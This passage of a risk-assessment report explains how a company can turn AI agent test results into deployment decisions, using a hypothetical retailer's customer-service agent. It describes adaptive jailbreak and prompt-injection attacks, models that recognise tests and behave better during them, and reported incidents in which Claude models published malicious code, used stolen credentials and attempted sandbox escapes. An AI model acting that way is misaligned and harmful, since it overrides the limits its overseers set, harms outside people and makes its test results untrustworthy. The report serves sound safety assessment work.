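Skilled attackers offer a way round some of this, because a risk team can ask whether they would have found a fault if there were one. Kaur compares two probabilities: q₁, the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against a system with the fault, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable system. If n independent campaigns all fail, the evidence in favour of the acceptable system is

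evidence in bits = n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

and each bit doubles the odds.

| Success against a faulty system (q₁) | Success against an acceptable system (q₀) | Failed campaigns | Evidence | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 to 1 |

Both kinds of campaign have a 90% attack success rate against faulty systems. But when q₀ is 0.85, an acceptable system resists only 15% of campaigns and a faulty one resists 10%. The acceptable system is only 1.5 times as likely to resist, so even five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one failed campaign of the other kind. A campaign may succeed against an acceptable system because the judge raises a false alarm, or because a persistent attacker finds a minor failure that the company could tolerate.

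The figures in the table are invented. The vendor might measure q₁ on a positive control by removing the check that stops the agent from exporting customer records and counting how many red teams find the fault without being told about it. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their red teams break them. The control can mislead because a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, and because a model that recognises a test may hide a fault that the control would reveal.

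Measuring q₀ is harder because the tester needs a system already known to be acceptable. When q₀ can't be measured, Kaur advises using an upper bound on it, which understates the evidence.

A few trial campaigns won't give a precise estimate of either number. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the positive control, the true q₁ could be as low as 0.61 at 95% confidence. If one of ten succeeds against an acceptable system, q₀ could be as high as 0.39. With those two values, a failed campaign changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 9 if the observed rates were exact.

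A campaign of 100 linked messages counts as one trial, because the attacker may follow one wrong idea throughout and fail 100 times for the same reason. The measured success rate of 0.9 also describes whole campaigns. Applying it to each message would count one unsuccessful campaign as 317 bits of evidence, which would amount to certainty.

### Counting what engineers knew before the test

Littlewood and Strigini argued that most of the confidence in a very reliable system has to come from somewhere other than testing. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of using such prior knowledge without claiming more of it than the engineers have. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started from the fact that experts are rarely certain of a safety claim. Strigini (2025) gives an example in slides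 for a workshop. If engineers are 90% sure that the chance of an accident per mission is one in 10 million, but it could be one in 100 if they are wrong, the overall chance is

90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the engineers are wrong.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show how operation without failures reduces this doubt. Suppose the retailer's engineers are 90% confident that the agent causes a breach in at most 1 in 10 million conversations. The risk team wants to be 95% confident of a much weaker claim, that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. A standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which the engineers can't honestly supply. The conservative method considers every set of probabilities that fits their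 one statement and uses the set that gives the least confidence in the risk team's claim after the test.

For a clean result, the worst case is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 100,000, where a false claim is hardest to expose. If θ is the engineers' confidence, ε the rate they believe in and p the claimed limit, then

confidence after n clean conversations = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

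| Confidence before the test | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| Not used (3/n rule) | 300,000 |

A well-founded prior cuts the required testing by three-quarters, but a weak one increases it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, who used no prior, calculated that a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers. With Zhao and colleagues' method, the requirement falls to 69 million miles if engineers are 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer, and rises to 476 million if they are 10% confident.

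The saving has limits. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter than the rate the engineers vouched for, so the retailer's engineers could not use their prior to claim a rate of 1 in 100 million. A single failure also reverses the saving. For one target that Zhao and colleagues examined, a death during testing raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million by the classical method. The requirement rises because a conservative assessor must allow that a car meeting the goal might be almost perfect, which would make a death strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

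To justify the 90% confidence, Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety systems that don't rely on machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The retailer's equivalent would be ordinary software that lets the agent open only one customer's record per conversation. A good pass rate would be a poor justification if the team then counted the same tests again as new evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability that people now want from driverless cars.

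Later work deals with imperfect evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that record that a car's safety monitor made an error, but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. Assessors using such logs could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they tried to be cautious. The retailer would have a similar problem if its logs recorded a privacy error but not how many customers it affected.

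Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose releasing a new system on a small scale and expanding as evidence of safe operation accumulates. For the retailer, this would limit the harm from accidental breaches, but it would protect less against thieves, who may ignore the agent until it handles enough customers to be worth attacking.

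### Combining the methods and checking them

Tail extrapolation and importance sampling suit failures that occur at random, while red-team campaigns are better at finding triggers that an attacker could reuse. Knowledge of the system's design is relevant to both kinds of failure.

A risk team can combine some of this evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose engineers who have inspected the retailer's agent are 90% confident that no attacker can make it export the customer database, which is odds of 9 to 1. A red team then tries and fails to make it do so. If that failure is nine times as likely when the engineers are right as when they are wrong, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If the inspection justified only 50% confidence and the failure was only 1.5 times as likely, the result would be 60%. The odds can't be multiplied this way if the engineers and the red team overlooked the same kind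 of attack.

None of these studies tested its forecasts against real catastrophic events. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments with queries written by an AI model, and the studies of rarer events checked their estimates by brute-force sampling from small models. Williams and colleagues did compare forecasts with real use, but only for behaviour common enough to count. They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. At that rate, the retailer would have 30 breaches a year. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In October 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* described rare-event analysis of these models as still at an early stage.

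In other industries, however, disasters have tested engineers' prior confidence. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a safety assessment made before operation can be. A risk team whose engineers report 90% confidence should ask how often engineers who were that confident about similar systems were right.

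## Do test results hold once the system is in use?

The retailer's 417 clean tests for data leakage give an upper bound of 0.72% on the agent's failure rate, but only for the mix of requests in the tests. For example, two customers who share an address might be involved in just one of the 417 tests but in 10% of real conversations. If the agent reveals the other customer's details in 20% of such cases and never leaks data otherwise, it has an 80% chance of passing every test. It would still leak data in 2% of real conversations, almost three times the upper bound.

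To carry a bound over from tests to real use, a tester needs an assumption that links the two. One possible assumption limits how much the mix of requests can differ. If no kind of request is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, and the agent handles each kind equally well in both, then

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in tests

In the example, w is about 42, because shared addresses come up in 10% of conversations but only 1 in 417 tests. The upper bound for real use is then about 30%, which is correct but not very useful. If customers make a kind of request that the tests left out, w has no limit, and the tests give no upper bound.

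A tester can do better by reporting a separate result for each kind of request, so that the retailer can weight the results by its own traffic. But each kind needs enough tests, because a single test with no failure on shared addresses still leaves an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate.

### How much test prompts resemble real ones

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure was based on the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network to compare meanings. On both measures, prompts from the same benchmark had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 to 0.19, compared with about 0.06 to the real queries. The two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that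 either represents real use.

Attacks ought to look different from ordinary questions, so this result is less damaging to the benchmarks than it sounds. Kaur acknowledges that the real queries came from ordinary use, and that an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from them but still be close to real attacks. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a pass rate on these benchmarks does not estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure. To find out whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large public collection of such attacks. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one should take priority over making the existing benchmarks bigger.

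### Attackers who respond to the defence

Even a perfect sample of last year's attacks would not represent an adaptive attacker, who adjusts each attempt based on the system's last response. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

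For two defences against prompt injection, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search by Nasr and colleagues that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, in which people succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

These rates don't predict how often a defence will fail in use. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power, let some see the model's internal workings, and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. Part of the increase comes from allowing many tries at each goal, which changes what the rate counts. But real attackers can make many tries too, so a rate near zero on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a system will withstand a determined attacker.

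Kaur recommends that testers also report how much more often attacks succeed when they are of a kind the developer has not seen. If the retailer's agent failed 1% of tests with familiar kinds of attack and 15% with unfamiliar ones, the 15% would be the better guide to what a creative thief could do.

Newer models seem harder to break. Participants in Gray Swan's first competition broke every model on every behaviour, while those in the later one failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 on most behaviours. However, the two competitions had different targets and rules.

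However, attackers don't have to start from scratch with each agent. Zou reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks in the first competition also worked on other models. A thief might collect ten attacks that had worked elsewhere. If each had an independent 15% chance of working on the retailer's agent, the chance of at least one working would be 80%. The true chance is probably lower, because attacks that exploit the same weakness tend to succeed or fail together.

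### A result belongs to one version

A failure rate describes a particular model with particular instructions, tools and permissions. If the vendor switches the retailer's agent to a new model or lets it read emails from suppliers, the old rate describes a version of the agent that is no longer in use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has shown how quickly a test result can go out of date. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and had AI models try to break into it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives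 the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, respectively. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra less than five months later, from 10 to 13 November.

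More attempts with the older model would not have helped, because a bound on one model's success rate does not apply to a different model. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed ten independent attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would be 26%. By the same reasoning, 11 successes in 11 runs put the lower bound for GPT-6 Astra at 76%.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results still matter for certificates because AIUC-1's requirement on cyber misuse relies mainly on the model developer's capability tests. A vendor that had submitted results for GPT-5.6 Sol would need new ones after moving to GPT-6 Astra.

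The same upgrade made the model more likely to refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. Meanwhile, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate on the easy challenges in one suite of hacking tests rose from 14% to 63%. Multiplying the two rates gives a crude estimate of how often each model would both agree to help and succeed:

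| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with a jailbreak request | 41% | 8.5% |
| Succeeds at an easy hacking challenge | 14% | 63% |
| Product | 5.7% | 5.4% |

The two tests used different tasks, so the product is only an illustration. On this estimate the danger hardly changed, but a risk team that looked only at the failure rate would think it had fallen by about 80%.

A model can also change without getting a new name. *The Last Ones* is an earlier AISI network that, by AISI's estimate, would take a person 20 hours to break into. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview broke into it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the original version. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would still produce an improvement at least that large nearly one time in five. But the newer version also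 broke into a second network, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it probably was more capable. If a certificate named only "Claude Mythos Preview", a buyer would not know which version the tester had used.

### What quarterly retesting catches

AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every three months, which is frequent enough to catch large, lasting changes before they cost much. If a model update raised the retailer's failure rate for improper refunds from 1.4% to 10%, the next 417 tests would produce about 42 failures instead of 6. An update at a random time would go untested for about six weeks on average. At 200 attempts a month, the agent would grant about 26 extra refunds in that time, costing the retailer about $1,300. Six weeks would be far too long if the update instead made the agent export customer records on request.

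Quarterly tests are poor at catching very rare faults and changes that are too small to distinguish easily from chance. They also miss problems that come and go between tests, such as a permission that an engineer grants for a holiday sale and removes afterwards. If the tester reuses the same attacks every quarter, a rising pass rate may show only that the vendor has fixed those particular attacks.

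Attackers improve even when the agent stays the same. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means how long a task takes a human expert. At that pace, it would grow by 56% between quarterly tests and almost sixfold over the 12 months of an AIUC-1 certificate. Newer models have exceeded the projection.

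A thief could use these models to look for weaknesses in the retailer's agent, although hacking a network is a different task from tricking a chatbot. Retesting the agent after every significant change would catch its faults sooner, but would not help against attackers who get better tools while the agent stays the same.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it, which would make its pass rate too high. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions and asked whether each was a test. A model's score was roughly how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest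 model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

Li and colleagues note that their real interactions came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. They also found that the results depended on which model wrote the replies. Every judge rated replies by Claude models as more like real use, so a careless choice of examples could change the ranking.

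A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested and found very few. Such remarks are common in other settings. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which show the rate rising from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without writing that it has.

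The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding such reasoning made it less common. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models whose output mentions that they are being tested also often behave more safely.

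However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on behaviour. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The experiments that added or removed the reasoning are better evidence of cause, but they may not apply to other models or other kinds of misbehaviour. At least one outside evaluator has withheld its assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

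A risk team can work out how much recognition could matter. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, then

observed rate = a × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

If the retailer's agent recognised 80% of the unsafe tool call tests as tests and passed all of those, its observed failure rate of 1.4% would mean it failed about 7% of the rest. That 7% would be the better estimate for real use. If it also recognised 80% of the 417 tests in which it leaked no data, only about 83 of them would provide any evidence about leakage in real use, and the upper bound on the leakage rate would rise from 0.72% to 3.5%.

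Whether an agent stays as cautious in use as it was in testing depends largely on how it recognises a test. If a fake system notice in an order record makes it cautious, it should be just as cautious when a real thief plants one. If it is cautious because every customer in the test is called Jane Doe, that caution will disappear with real customers. The retailer can reduce the second problem by giving testers a copy of its system with realistic names, orders and dates.

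### Models that took the real internet for a test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded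 that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic reran this case, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An obviously artificial test might therefore still have been informative about this model, if it was realistic about what the model had permission to do.

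A model's belief that it is in a simulation can make failures more common as well as less common. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models caused severe harm only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Their rates may overstate how often they would cause severe harm on the real internet, or understate it if they wrongly conclude there that they are in a simulation.

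In a separate exercise, AISI deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of that exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

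### Do test rates predict incidents?

The most direct way to test whether pass rates predict risk would be to record many systems' failure rates before launch, then count the incidents the same versions cause in use. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for certified agents. Williams and colleagues studied behaviour common enough to count in ChatGPT traffic. They found that a representative sample of past conversations predicted changes in that behaviour well, but deliberately difficult prompts barely did better than chance.

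Anthropic's assessment gives some discouraging evidence about more serious failures. The company writes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

The audits had also compared two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without it scored slightly worse, but the difference was too small to act on, since scores usually varied at least that much between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

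After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight models in two kinds of scenario. One was the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. The other gave models coding tasks they could not complete without breaking out of a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape | Involved in one of the four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | An early version |
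| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | No |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first scenario, but Anthropic designed that scenario after seeing what Mythos 5 had done. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four separate runs, has a lower rate in that scenario than four models that were not involved in any of the incidents. The test may still be informative, because some models may have had many more chances than others to cause an incident. The models rank differently in the two scenarios, even though both concern a willingness to cross boundaries. A buyer who saw only the sandbox results would think Mythos 5.1 had no such problem.

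The test rates are also thousands of times higher than the frequency of the incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Both figures can be accurate, because the new tests deliberately put a model in a situation that seldom arises by accident. To predict incidents from the test rate, Anthropic would need to know how often that situation arises, and it says it doesn't know.

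Improper refunds are so common that a study of customer-service agents could get results on them within months. Data breaches would take much longer. An insurer might follow 100 agents, half with high failure rates in testing and half with low ones. If the first half really did cause twice as many breaches, the insurer would need to observe between 50 and 60 breaches to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each agent had a 1% chance of a breach each year, that would take more than 50 years.

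If vendors fix the faults that testers find, the agents that failed most in testing may become some of the safest in use. This would weaken the relationship between test results and safety in use, so a study of that relationship should use failure rates measured after the last fix, on attacks the vendor has not seen.

Researchers also have to find the incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the one involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. A study that ended in July would have recorded no incidents for that model.

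## How should a risk team use the rates with other evidence?

A risk team can work pass and fail rates into a deployment decision in six steps:

1. Check that the certificate covers the agent the company will actually use.
2. Obtain the number of tests, the failures and their severity in each category.
3. Estimate the losses that those results leave possible.
4. Let the rates decide only about failures the company can afford.
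5. For the others, limit what the agent can do and check that the limits hold.
6. Write down the argument for deployment, and reopen it when something changes.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in July 2026, discloses the company's commercial interest in certification and argues that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for, institutional and supervisory judgment".

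### Does the certificate cover this agent?

The retailer's risk team should first write down the agent's operating envelope, meaning the tasks, users, data, tools and limits the company has approved for it. The team can then compare the envelope with the certificate's scope. Both columns here are hypothetical.

| | Certificate's scope | Retailer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version in use in June | A newer version |
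| Tools | Order lookup, refunds | Order lookup, refunds, address changes |
| Text the agent reads | Chats and order records | Chats, order records and supplier emails |
| Refund limit | $200 | $200 |

Only the refund limit matches. Nobody has tested the address tool, and supplier emails give attackers a new place to plant instructions. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that a certificate with a scope as vague as "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

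Suppose the retailer leaves address changes and supplier emails out of the launch, and the vendor repeats the tests on the newer model. The agent again fails 6 of 417 tests for unsafe tool calls and none of the 417 for data leakage.

### From counts to monthly losses

The team then multiplies each upper bound by the number of attacks it expects. Suppose it expects 1,000 a month in each category, all about as hard to resist as the tests. The upper bound for data leakage is 0.72%, so the agent could leak data up to about seven times a month even though it passed every leakage test. If the 417 tests are variants of only 17 templates, that rises to about 14. The upper bound for unsafe tool calls is 2.82%, or about 28 improper refunds a month. The agent can refund at most $200 at a time, so these would cost up to $5,640.

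The agent might never leak anything, but if the tests were the retailer's only evidence, it would have to be able to tolerate seven leaks a month. Even that figure assumes that real attackers are no better than the tester.

The retailer can estimate the number of attacks from the fraud attempts its human staff already see, although a new agent may attract more. AIUC lists other measures of exposure that need no testing, including how much money the agent can move and how fast, how many records it can open, and how long staff would take to detect, contain and reverse a mistake.

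The team should decide what losses it would accept before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to change the limit. The FSB's consultation draft of June 2026 also favors setting thresholds in advance. It describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business because the model did not consistently outperform the older one in tests and because its training data did not represent the data it would process in use.

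If the retailer had set a limit of $6,000 a month for improper refunds, the agent would meet it until attacks reached about 1,060 a month. The team should therefore track the number of attacks after launch as well as the losses.

### Which failures can a rate decide?

| Severity | Example | What should carry the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Small and recoverable | An improper refund of up to $200 | The failure rate and exposure |
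| Harm to one customer | The agent shows a customer's address to a stranger | The failure rate, with a limit on how many customers one fault can affect |
| Possible injury | The agent says a recalled heater is safe | A fixed answer taken from the recall list |
| Catastrophic | The agent exports the customer database | Limits on what the agent can do, with tests as supporting evidence |

A single test category can include failures from different tiers. Data leakage, for example, covers both leaking one address and exporting the whole database. If each leaked address costs the retailer $500 to put right, about seven a month cost about $3,600, which it may be able to afford. One exported database costs $2 million, and a clean result on 417 tests does not rule out either kind of leak.

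Vendors should have some information about severity, because AIUC-1 calls for them to define severity levels for their risk categories. The retailer still has to adjust those levels to its own customers. A leaked address is usually a nuisance, but it could be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

### Why a refund cap beats another thousand tests

Suppose the retailer could either pay for 1,000 more tests of unsafe tool calls or lower the refund limit from $200 to $50. Suppose also that the agent would fail 14 of the new tests, at about the same rate as before, and that every successful attacker takes the maximum refund.

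| | Upper bound on failure rate | Largest refund | Upper bound on monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.82% | $200 | $5,640 |
| 1,000 more tests | 2.04% | $200 | $4,080 |
| Lower cap | 2.82% | $50 | $1,410 |

The extra tests would give the retailer a better estimate of its losses, but they would reduce those losses only if they found a fault that the vendor then fixed. If the agent's true failure rate is 1.4%, the retailer loses about $2,900 a month with or without the tests. With the lower cap, it loses about $720.

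With the cap, staff would have to handle legitimate refunds above $50. If there are 500 of these a month and each takes $2 of staff time, the cap costs $1,000 a month and is worth having. But at the launch traffic assumed earlier (200 attacks averaging $50), improper refunds cost only $140 a month, so the cap would not pay for itself.

A thief can also get round a cap by asking for several small refunds, so the retailer needs a limit on speed as well:

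largest loss = value per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it

If refunds are capped at $50 each and 40 an hour, a fraud that runs for 12 hours overnight can cost the retailer at most $24,000. This maximum does not depend on the failure rate, so it holds even if every attack works, provided that ordinary software enforces both limits and the agent cannot change them.

### Limits for the failures nobody can afford

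The retailer can limit access to the customer database in the same way, by giving the agent no export tool and having the account tool return only the logged-in customer's record. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

The team then needs evidence that the limits work. An engineer can bypass the model and call the tools directly, as if an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. The engineer might request a refund of $200.01, a negative refund, two simultaneous refunds on one order, and another customer's record. Because the tools follow fixed rules, testing a few dozen well-chosen cases and reading the code can justify more confidence than thousands of chats with the agent.

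*12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (DIGIT, 2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found in testing that attackers could manipulate its AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. An adversarial test might count each attempt as a failure, but the agent's permissions determine whether the attempt does any damage.

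Human approval is another limit. The FSB's draft suggests requiring it for transactions above a set value and investigating staff who approve everything the agent recommends. The retailer could check its staff more directly by adding 20 fake improper refunds to their queue. If they caught 18, the upper bound on the share they miss would still be 28%, so approval by one employee is a weaker limit than a cap in software.

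Capability evaluations measure the most a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. If a model cannot do something dangerous, how often it refuses matters less. These evaluations are useful evidence about cyber attacks or weapons, where success takes skill, as long as they were run on the model version in use. They are of little use for assessing the risk to the retailer's database, because any model that can call a tool could export the records if an export tool existed.

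Monitoring limits how long a failure lasts. The FSB's draft recommends watching for agents that query databases or open customer records beyond what their task needs. It also mentions recording an agent's reasoning at each decision. AIUC objects that a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took, and prefers records of tool calls, permissions, approvals and results. Those records suit the retailer better, because a log of opened customer records shows a leak regardless of what the model wrote about it.

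The retailer can also release the agent in stages, perhaps to 5% of customers at first, with a $50 cap. If staff check 10,000 real conversations and find no accidental leaks, the upper bound on the accidental leak rate among customers like these falls to about 0.03%. These conversations are much better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

### How much evidence is enough?

Kaur's decision rule compares two mistakes, deploying an unsafe agent and delaying a safe one. If P is the probability, after all the evidence, that the agent is unsafe, the company should deploy when

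P × cost of unsafe deployment ≤ (1 − P) × cost of needless delay

Rearranging gives the threshold introduced earlier, τ = 1 / (L × O). Here L is the first cost divided by the second, and O is the odds that the agent is unsafe, as estimated before the new evidence. The new evidence must therefore favour safety by at least L × O to 1.

Suppose deploying an agent that attackers can use to export the database would cost the retailer $2 million, and a month's delay would cost $20,000 in extra staff time, so L is 100. Engineers who have inspected the agent put the chance of such a fault at 10%, so O is 1 to 9. The new evidence must then favour safety by about 11 to 1.

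If a red-team campaign is nine times as likely to fail against a safe agent as against an unsafe one, a single failed campaign is not quite enough evidence to justify deployment. It leaves a 1 in 82 chance that the agent is unsafe, so the expected loss is about $24,400 from deployment, compared with about $19,800 from delay. A second failed campaign, by a team that starts afresh, would cut the expected loss from deployment to about $2,700.

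Passive tests can meet the same standard only for common failures. A tester needs 478 clean tests to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by 11 to 1, but about 480,000 to favour a rate of 1 in 200,000 over 1 in 100,000 by the same ratio.

Under this rule, limiting the damage a fault can cause is valuable because it reduces the evidence needed to deploy. Suppose the retailer restricts the account tool so that the same fault would cost $20,000 instead of $2 million. L falls to 1, L × O falls to 0.11, and the retailer already has enough evidence to deploy. If there were a 1% chance that the restriction failed, the expected cost of an unsafe deployment would be about $40,000 and L × O would be about 0.22, which is still low enough to deploy.

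Kaur's rule assumes that the company can put a price on both mistakes. If a breach would close the business, or if most of the harm would fall on customers, $2 million is too low for L. The rule also allows for only two possible states of the agent. In practice, it is useful mainly because the team has to state its costs and prior doubts openly, which the team should do before the results arrive.

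### What to request from the vendor

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each category of harm. Most buyers could not use all of them, and a buyer can calculate several from the others. The table lists the fields that would most change the retailer's decision, with hypothetical answers for data leakage.

| Field | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|
| Category and type of attacker | Data leakage, by a customer in the chat or through text in an order record |
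| What counts as one trial | One attempt with a fixed attack |
| Trials and failures | 417 and 0 |
| Variants | 17 templates with about 25 variants each |
| Upper bound, allowing for variants | 1.4% |
| Result on a positive control | The tests exposed a planted leak in 9 of 10 runs |
| Result on a system known to be acceptable | The tests reported a leak in 0 of 10 runs |
| Result on kinds of attack new to the vendor | 0 failures in 60 tests |
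| Failures too rare for these tests | Export of the database; see the account tool's restrictions |

The last field may be the most useful. For such failures, Kaur wants the tester to state that a clean result cannot certify the system and to name the other evidence the company relies on. A vendor that leaves the field empty has probably not thought about the retailer's worst case.

Kaur's template has no fields for severity or the judge's error rates, so a buyer should request both. The buyer should also ask for the test date, the agent version, and the number of attempts the judge could not score.

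Vendors already hold much of this information, but a buyer should expect gaps. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to account for related tests.

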